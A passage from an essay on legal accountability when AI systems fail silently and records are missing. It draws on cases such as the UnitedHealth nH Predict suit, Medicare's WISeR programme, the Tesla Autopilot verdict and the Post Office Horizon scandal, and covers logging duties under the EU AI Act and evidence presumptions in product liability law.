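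A common objection is that people chose to build and use the machine. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that software cannot bear responsibility, so responsibility stays with the people and institutions that designed, configured, bought and benefited from the software. This seems right about accountability. The bank cannot predict which payslip its agent will misread, but it can test the agent to estimate how often it invents a figure. The bank also decides whether to use the agent and whether an officer has to look at the photographs.

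The objection is less conclusive about moral blame. If the bank tested its agent carefully and the agent then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect, perhaps no one acted badly. The bank could still owe the applicant an explanation and compensation.

Missing records are a separate problem from Matthias's responsibility gap, which would remain even if investigators knew every fact about a decision. When records are missing, someone may well be at fault, but investigators cannot tell who. To judge the bank's choice to use the agent, they would mainly need test results and approvals from before the launch. The bank could have kept those even if it stored nothing about this loan.

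### The argument from missing records

The claim that missing records weaken accountability rests on an argument like this:

1. To hold someone to account for a harm, a forum must find out what happened and who was at fault.
2. It can do so only with records of the decision.
3. When a probabilistic system fails silently, those records are often missing.
4. The forum therefore often cannot hold anyone to account.

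The premise that records are often missing is true of many organisations, though mostly because of what they choose to store. The other two premises are too strong.

A forum can sometimes hold an organisation answerable for an outcome without finding fault. Montgomery describes a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline answerable, without anyone having to establish why the chatbot gave that answer.

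Judging by outcomes reduces the need for records but does not remove it. The passenger still had to show what the chatbot had told him, and he had kept a screenshot. The loan applicant would have to show that the bank lent her money she could not afford to repay. She could do that with her payslips and the loan contract, and would not need to establish the agent's reasoning.

Judging organisations only by outcomes can also make them avoid difficult cases. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A bank that had to pay for every unaffordable loan might stop lending to anyone with an irregular income, including people who would have repaid.

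The argument also leaves out a condition, since even a complete record changes nothing unless the forum has the power to act on it.

### What a pattern can prove

Evidence from many cases can show that a system is at fault even when there is no record of any single decision. Suppose the bank assigned 20,000 applications at random, half to its agent and half to its officers, and later deleted all the payslips. There were 900 defaults in the agent's half and 600 in the officers' half. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that the agent made worse decisions and order the bank to stop using it.

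The figures say much less about any one borrower. About 300 of the agent's 900 defaults would not have happened if officers had handled the applications, assuming the agent never prevented a default that an officer would have caused. For a given borrower among the 900, the chance that the agent made the difference is therefore one in three. In general, if the agent multiplies the default rate by R, that chance is

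(R − 1) / R

The probability that the agent caused a particular borrower's loss exceeds one half only when R, the ratio of the loss rate with the agent to the rate without it, is above 2. Suppose 900 borrowers lost the same amount and the agent caused 300 of those losses, but no records show which ones. A court could order the bank to pay each borrower a third of the loss. The bank would pay the right total, but 600 people would receive money for harm the agent did not cause, and the other 300 would receive only a third of what they were owed. Individual records could show which 300 borrowers the bank should compensate in full.

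### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows what evidence about a pattern can establish and how much it leaves open to dispute. The case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of physicians to deny care to people in its Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public health insurance for older Americans.

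The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealth denies the allegation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that its subsidiary naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who may approve care but not deny it. According to the memorandum, about 122 physicians make denial decisions case by case, without relying on nH Predict. The company accepts that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay.

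Both sides could be partly right, because if the tool's estimate brings a review forward, a denial can also come earlier, even though a physician makes it. A record of the physician's signature would not settle the dispute. Evidence about how the company managed its staff could be more useful. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the target would be evidence about thousands of decisions.

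In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the nH Predict tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce performance evaluations of staff who recommend care and documents on the work of its AI review board. It does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines.

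That exemption makes sense for this lawsuit. The surviving claims concern a contract in which UnitedHealth promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court has to find out who decided. It can do that without knowing whether the tool's estimates were accurate. But a patient who wanted to show that her own estimate was wrong would need the material that the order exempts.

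According to a Senate report the court also cited, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth introduced naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone. The increase also does not show that the additional denials were wrong. The court used the report to decide which documents were relevant, and it has not found that UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

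Another widely repeated figure, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", comes from the complaint. Potter explains that the plaintiffs allege about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would be untested, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%.

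UnitedHealth Group says that, under a procedure that the Medicare agency regulates, members receive a notice when their coverage is ending but a detailed explanation only if they appeal. If the plaintiffs' figure for appeals is right, almost no one received the detailed explanation.

The plaintiffs are seeking compensation under a theory that does not require them to prove that each denial was wrong. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure of damages is the extra amount that customers paid for a review process they did not receive. In August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against this theory, based on having filed its rates with regulators.

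In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected customers, and said the case should be ready for trial by 6 December 2027. Old records have already slowed the case. InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that UnitedHealth missed a deadline for producing documents partly because some went back nearly nine years.

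### Medicare's AI programme

In January 2026, the US government also began using AI in the traditional, public part of Medicare. The programme, WISeR, covers 13 medical services in six states. Healthcare providers who want assurance that Medicare will pay must ask in advance, and private companies use AI to assess the requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records in March and published about 1,000 pages in September.

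Across the programme, the records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Providers were supposed to get an answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Some providers complained that patients were waiting in pain.

The companies earn money from the requests they deny, unless an appeal reverses the denial. Low scores for accuracy and speed reduce their payments by only 5% to 10%. If a company denied 25% more requests than it should, all of equal value, it would earn about 12% more than if it had denied the right number, even after a 10% reduction. This assumes that patients did not get the extra denials reversed.

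None of this shows how many denials were wrong or what the AI recommended in any of them. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* reports the Medicare agency's position that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. An investigator would need to compare the AI's recommendations with the clinicians' decisions to test that. EFF had asked for any tests of accuracy and bias, but in September it still saw the workings of the companies' AI systems as an open question.

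An approval could be just as uninformative. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told the agency that its software was not ready and that the company would automatically approve all requests until it was. A file from that period might contain an approval of a request that neither a person nor an AI had considered.

The agency can act on such information, and it required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its work. Patients and the public have much less power, and they obtained the records only through a lawsuit. On 27 October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 further pages and called for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions. EFF campaigns on this issue, so its selection from the records may emphasise the failures, but it has published the documents for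 others to check.

### Appealing against a secret score

Evidence about a whole programme does little to help someone overturn a single decision. Teachers in Houston, Texas, faced this problem when their school district judged them using a statistical model made by the software company SAS. The model estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results compared with other teachers, and a low score could contribute to a teacher losing their job.

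SAS treated its program as a trade secret and did not disclose it to the teachers or even to the district. Teachers could see their scores but could not recalculate them, so they had no way to detect a typing error in the data or a mistake in the code. Errors were also difficult to correct because each score depended on the others, so a new analysis for one teacher could change everyone else's scores.

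In May 2017, a federal magistrate judge ruled that the teachers could take their claim of unfair procedure to trial. He found that they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He did not find that any score was wrong, and he rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims. The case settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as nobody could verify them.

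Without the missing information, no teacher could show that her own score was wrong, so an individual appeal was hopeless. But the fact that teachers could not check their scores became the main argument against the district's whole policy. The judge reasoned that if a public body makes decisions in a way that people cannot contest, the remedy is to end the policy. He did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets.

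Private companies usually don't owe people the constitutional protections that helped the Houston teachers. The loan applicant could ask the bank to correct her income, but if the bank deleted the photograph and she no longer had the payslip, she might have to ask her employer for a copy. She is still better off than the teachers, because someone outside the bank can supply the correct figure.

### Dividing the blame for a crash

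When several parties contributed to a harm, a forum may know that something went wrong but too little to decide who should pay for it. A crash in Key Largo, Florida, led to a dispute of this kind. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

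The plaintiffs sued McGee separately and settled with him. Tesla insisted that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that Autopilot had nothing to do with it, according to Fortune (2025). Before the trial, the court held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains.

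In August 2025, the jury put most of the blame on the driver but found Tesla 33% responsible. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case* reports that $200 million of the $243 million award was punitive. The remaining $43 million would be a third of about $130 million in total compensation. Each percentage point of blame was therefore worth about $1.3 million before punitive damages, so the evidence used to divide the blame mattered a great deal.

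Some of that evidence came from the car. The plaintiffs told the jury that Tesla had hidden or lost video and data, which they then recovered themselves and used to help reconstruct the moments before the crash. Tesla objected that this evidence was "highly prejudicial but irrelevant" (Fortune, 2025). Tesla has also said that it made a mistake and had believed it did not have the data.

The verdict holds Tesla partly responsible for the crash, but it is not a finding that the company concealed anything. In a July 2026 commentary on limits to punitive damages, the electric vehicle news site Electrek wrote in passing that a judge had sanctioned Tesla for withholding crash data.

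The case could probably have gone ahead without the data. Plaintiffs can try to prove a design defect from engineering documents and the company's advertising, because the defect affects every car with that design. McGee had also survived and could describe what he had done. But a record of the last few seconds before the crash makes it easier to decide how much the driver and the car each contributed. If McGee had died and the data had been lost, the jury would have had far less evidence to test Tesla's account against.

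It also helped that the case was worth enough to justify searching for the data. A family suing over a death can find lawyers and experts who will take that risk. The applicant for a €12,000 loan probably cannot, so the same loss of records could end her case.

In February 2026, the trial judge upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August. The Chamber and other business groups had asked the court in July to set the verdict aside. The division of blame and the punitive award could still change.

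### When another company holds the evidence

Tesla made the car and its software, so it was the obvious place to look for data, but many AI decisions involve several companies. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The company using a system, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of that evidence.

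Business customers often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service. Piernot notes that these logs tend to omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds and any later processing. In the loan example, the bank might have the three photographs and the figure of €2,600 but not the prompt, which the agent's supplier wrote. If the supplier instructed the model to fill in every field, the supplier contributed to the error. If the supplier instructed it to leave unreadable fields blank and the model still filled them in, the supplier has a better defence.

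A court can order the bank to compensate the applicant without first deciding whether the bank or its supplier was at fault, and leave the bank to recover some of the money from the supplier. The missing prompt then becomes the bank's problem, because without it the bank cannot show what the supplier did wrong. This gives banks a reason to demand access to such records when they buy a system, although a small lender may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company.

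Companies that divide the work can also blame one another for harm. Montgomery discusses Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday software and received only rejections. Mobley alleges that the software discriminated, for example by treating gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. Workday answers that its software evaluates qualifications and that the employers decide. In June 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco allowed his claims to proceed, which does not establish that they are true.

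Montgomery's broader complaint is that an institution can blame either the software or a human reviewer, whichever is convenient. She uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. A fuller record could protect that person. A record showing only that the loan officer clicked "approve" would make the officer look responsible for the false income. If it also showed that the screen displayed €2,600 without the photograph or any warning, the bank's screen design would look much worse.

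Courts can hold more than one party responsible. Montgomery notes that the judge in Mobley's case had already allowed a claim that a vendor can share liability when employers hand part of their hiring to its tools. This prevents either company from avoiding liability just by blaming the other, but someone still has to decide how much each should pay.

### Learning from an error

A wrong decision can be reversed without anyone finding out how it came about. In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes how facial-recognition software had identified her as a likely match. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December.

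Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, so clearing her did not require an explanation of the software's match. Her release therefore revealed little about what had gone wrong. The software might have ranked her face highly because the image was poor, or an officer might have treated a weak match as a strong one. Investigators might also have skipped checks that the software's manufacturer says are required.

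Each of these causes would need a different remedy, such as a minimum image quality, a clearer display of the match score or a rule against seeking a warrant on a match alone. The West Fargo police acknowledged "a few errors", including reliance on a partner agency's AI tools, and changed their AI policies. But Vagle writes that they did not specify how their policies or their use of AI had led to the arrest. Other police forces using similar software already had reason to know that it can contribute to a wrongful arrest, but without those details they could not learn from this case which of their own procedures to change.

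## What the law requires to be recorded and who loses when it is not

Lawmakers can require organisations to keep records, or they can decide who loses a dispute when records are missing. Suppose the bank in the loan example has no log of what its agent did. If the law required one, the bank might be fined, but the money would go to the state. Whether the applicant gets compensation could depend on a rule about who loses when there is no log.

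### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Cooley, these include systems for employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, so an agent that assesses applicants' creditworthiness would normally count as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the agent's supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

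The logging rule in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The rule sets minimum contents for logs of remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in camera footage, but not for logs of other high-risk systems, such as those used for credit. The biometric logs must contain the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. After a wrongful arrest like that of Angela Lipps, such a log would at least preserve the image and identify who had checked the match.

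Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers have the same duty for the logs they control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Banks keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

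Six months can be too short a time to keep records, because a silent failure may go unnoticed for longer. The bank could hardly argue that six months suits a five-year loan, but the Act does not specify a longer period for such cases.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A large company that breaks the logging duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

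### The postponed dates

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them were due to start. It set new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in credit, hiring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
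| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. A system that reaches the market before the rules apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and the exemption covers every system of the same type and model. A supplier that sells its loan agent to one bank in November 2027 could therefore sell the unchanged agent to other banks for years without adding a log. Suppliers of such agents often replace the underlying language model, so whether they keep the exemption will often depend on whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

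Some machines that can physically injure people fall largely outside these rules. Cars have their own safety legislation, and under the Omnibus, machinery is also covered mainly by its own. The Commission must add similar requirements to the machinery rules, including a duty to keep logs, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Whether a log would reveal a confident wrong answer

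Two draft standards would give providers more detail about what to log. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical basis, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard, defines traceability under Article 12 narrowly. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that a system operated as the version on the market and within its intended purpose. The loan agent would pass this test whether or not the third payslip showed €2,600, because the bank used the version it had bought and used it to read payslips.

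The draft's examples of events include changes in a system's accuracy and data quality. Logging these changes would help reveal drift, but one invented figure hardly affects either measure. An expected change that does not happen, such as a scheduled backup that never runs, also counts as an event. A log of such events could have exposed several of the failures in Wu's personal assistant, but it would not have exposed the invented income, because the software received a number as expected.

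*EU AI Act* (2025), published by the German engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft calls for logging information including error codes, severity levels, retries and fallbacks. An invented income would produce none of these. However, the draft also calls for logging during routine operation. If the supplier treats every document the agent reads as a routine event and stores the input and output, the log will contain both the blurred photograph and the invented figure.

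aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, describes how a log of every inference, meaning every time the model computes an output, can identify the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Someone first has to know that the behaviour was unwanted. Such a log would probably not reveal a confident wrong answer by itself, but it would help to explain one that the applicant or an auditor had already found.

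A supplier could go further and log low probabilities as events, for example whenever an extracted figure has a probability below 50%. That would have flagged the agent's €2,600, which had a probability of 40%, but it would miss the errors that models make at 95% confidence or more.

The European draft addresses logs that expire too early. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, logs must be kept long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. Harm means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the affected person is aware of it, so the definition suits silent failures well. Interference with rights can be economic, but the draft does not list financial loss as a harm in itself, so an unaffordable loan might not qualify.

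Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, lists both standards as still under development in July 2026. The international standard had reached its final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, shows its European adoption at the same stage. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the formal vote if the comment round has a positive result. Comments are then held for the next version, so objections to the narrow definition of traceability might come too late for the first edition.

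A published standard gives companies legal protection only once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will review each standard before submitting it for listing. After that, the law presumes that a provider who follows the listed standard complies with the requirements it covers. A supplier could meet its logging duty this way and still be unable to show what the agent read on the payslip.

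### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) includes rules about who loses when evidence is missing. It covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

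The manufacturer may hold most of the evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

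- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, for example because the technology is complex, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of the presumptions.

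The presumption about obvious malfunctions works for cases like a glass bottle exploding on the table, but it is of little use after a silent failure, because the system appears to be working normally.

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI tool that reads patients' records and recommends doses. A patient who weighs 46 kg receives a dose suitable for someone who weighs 64 kg, and suffers kidney damage. No log shows what weight the tool used. The tool might have misread her record, or a nurse might have typed the digits in the wrong order. Her claim against the developer depends partly on why there is no log:

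| Why the patient has no log | Effect on her claim |
|---|---|
| The developer has one but does not disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| The law required a logging function and the tool had none | The court presumes a defect |
| The developer never built one, and no law required it | No presumption for that reason alone |
| The hospital deleted it | No presumption against the developer for that reason alone |

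The directive's preamble gives a missing logging function as an example of a broken safety requirement. A breach of the AI Act's logging rule could therefore help an injured person win compensation. But if the dosing tool is a medical device, the logging duty will not apply until 2 August 2028, almost 20 months after the directive's new rules begin to cover products. Until then, the developer could leave out the log without triggering this presumption, unless another law required one.

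If the log never existed, the patient can't rely on the disclosure rule either, because the log was never at the developer's disposal. She would have to use the rule on excessive difficulty. According to the preamble, she would not need to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely.

Suppose tests show that the tool misreads one weight in 1,000, while nurses swap digits in one entry in 2,000. If these are the only possible causes, the chance that the tool was responsible is two in three. Courts will have to decide whether that is enough, and whether the tool is defective. A product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a tool that is right 999 times out of 1,000 might not be defective, even if it injured this patient.

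If the court does presume a defect, the missing log hurts the developer, because a record showing that the tool had read 46 kg correctly would have pointed to another cause.

None of this helps the loan applicant, because the directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with disclosure rules and a presumption for fault-based claims, which could have covered other kinds of loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

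### The English presumption and the Post Office

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly until Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had concluded that the requirement served little purpose.

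The presumption became notorious because of Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Horizon was conventional rather than probabilistic software, but its bugs could create false shortfalls in branch accounts without warning. The Post Office demanded that the sub-postmasters who ran the branches make up these shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, including some that other authorities prosecuted.

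A sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. Seema Misra asked repeatedly for more data before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

In 2019, a High Court judge found in a civil case that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, citing the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose evidence. Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation in 2024. The presumption gave the Post Office less reason to examine its own system before relying on it, but it was not the only cause of these convictions, because prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence.

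A system that is usually reliable can still lead to many false accusations. Suppose 11,000 branches each submit one account a week, and software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes about 57 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 57, a shortfall is as likely to come from the software as from theft.

The presumption makes even less sense for a probabilistic system. A language model can output a made-up income while computing its probabilities and selecting its tokens exactly as its developers intended. A court could accept that the model was working properly and still have no good reason to believe that the €2,600 figure is correct.

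From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on changing how criminal courts treat evidence that software generates. This did not itself change the law. The ministry wanted to treat evidence such as Horizon's accounts differently from everyday digital evidence such as text messages, because requiring proof that every phone was working would slow down ordinary trials. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists had suggested a compromise. The party relying on the software would first disclose the software's known faults and how they are managed, and would have to prove that the software was reliable only if the disclosure revealed a problem.

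### Missing records in the United States

American federal courts pay more attention to why the evidence disappeared. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic data once it can expect a lawsuit. If data is lost because the party didn't take those steps, and nobody can replace it, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

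This protects organisations whose records are incomplete for innocent reasons. But a silent failure gives an organisation no reason to expect a lawsuit, so it can delete its logs on schedule before the duty to preserve them begins.

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued separate guidance to criminal prosecutors in a memorandum, telling them to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did around its use of AI, what warnings there were and what the system itself did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the suggested questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

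The memorandum singles out zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs, with some exceptions. Prosecutors should ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company that used such a service to edit its advertising could presumably justify the choice easily. Robinson gives the harder example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, with no employee involved.

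*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the DOJ's guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular recordkeeping procedure. The guidance matters because prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges. They can give credit to a programme that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if it detected the problem early enough for the company to correct and report it. A company with missing records could therefore receive less leniency. Missing records do not prove a crime, however, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not create criminal liability by itself.

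In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), a senior official describes predictability as one of the aims. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) But a reasonableness test offers only limited predictability, because companies will have to learn from later cases which gaps prosecutors accept.

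Federal agencies have a more direct duty under the Federal Records Act, which requires them to document their decisions adequately, partly to protect the rights of people those decisions affect. In 2026 a dispute arose over when the prompts that federal employees type into AI tools count as records. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) warns that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions.

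Whether a prompt should be kept probably has to depend on what it was for. A request to correct the grammar of an email provides little evidence of any decision, but a request to summarise a benefit claimant's file and recommend whether to stop her payments may be the only evidence of what the official asked. If the agency keeps only the final letter, a court cannot see whether the official left a medical report out of the material given to the system. However, an official who has to decide at the time which prompts to keep may delete the ones that matter.

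### Logging and data protection

Duties to log can conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, that organisations should not collect or hold more personal data than they need. In principle, data protection law has priority. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law provides otherwise, and the Omnibus preserves the rule that, with limited exceptions, the Act does not affect the GDPR.

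The conflict is limited because the GDPR allows organisations to process personal data when a legal duty requires it and to keep data they need for legal claims. Organisations must also be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR, which requires records. But Article 12 of the AI Act does not specify what most systems must log. A bank will find it hard to show that storing whole payslips is necessary when the law refers only to relevant events.

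A more specific list would help both sides. For the loan agent, it could include the version of the system and each figure the agent extracted, along with the figure's probability and the strip of the image it came from. The strip would show that the income was unreadable, and the bank could delete the rest of the payslip, including the applicant's address and account number.

A company can still have evidence under zero data retention. A bank, for example, could forbid its AI provider to store anything and keep its own encrypted copy of the prompts and outputs. Robinson notes that it is not yet clear how American prosecutors will treat retention choices that companies make to comply with privacy laws.

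### Presumptions and honest gaps

A presumption of defect can make a company pay for harm it did not cause. Suppose 100 patients each claim €50,000 from the developer of the dosing tool, and a defect caused the injury in 60 cases. With full logs, the court would decide every case correctly. Suppose that without logs, patients who had to show a defect could prove only 20 of the 60 genuine claims. If the court instead presumed a defect, suppose the developer could disprove only 10 of the 40 unfounded claims.

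| Situation | Claims paid | Cost to the developer | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | 60 | €3 million | 0 |
| No logs, patients must prove a defect | 20 | €1 million | 40 |
| No logs, court presumes a defect | 90 | €4.5 million | 30 |

If the patients have to prove a defect, the developer saves €2 million by keeping no logs. With the presumption, the missing logs cost it €1.5 million, which gives it a reason to keep them. But the presumption still leads to 30 wrong results, all against the developer. A developer that lost its logs in a fire would pay as much as one that deliberately kept none.

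The Product Liability Directive limits this risk by letting manufacturers rebut every presumption and by requiring them to disclose only evidence at their disposal. A manufacturer whose logs burned would not face the presumption for failing to disclose. The same limits weaken the incentive to keep records, because a developer that never logged anything can also say it has nothing to disclose. The American requirement of intent protects honest companies further, but it leaves more of the loss with the people they injured.

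The objection that gaps can arise honestly is less persuasive when the organisation chose what to store. A bank, not the applicant, decides how long to keep a photograph of a payslip. If neither side can fill a gap, it seems fairer to place the loss on the side that could easily have prevented it. In the Horizon prosecutions, the loss fell on people who could neither inspect the software's records nor correct them.

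This reasoning is harder to apply to a small developer that followed a published standard but still lacks the one entry that would settle the case. A court could treat compliance with the standard as evidence in the developer's favour. But the European draft defines traceability so narrowly that compliance would be weak evidence that the dose was right.
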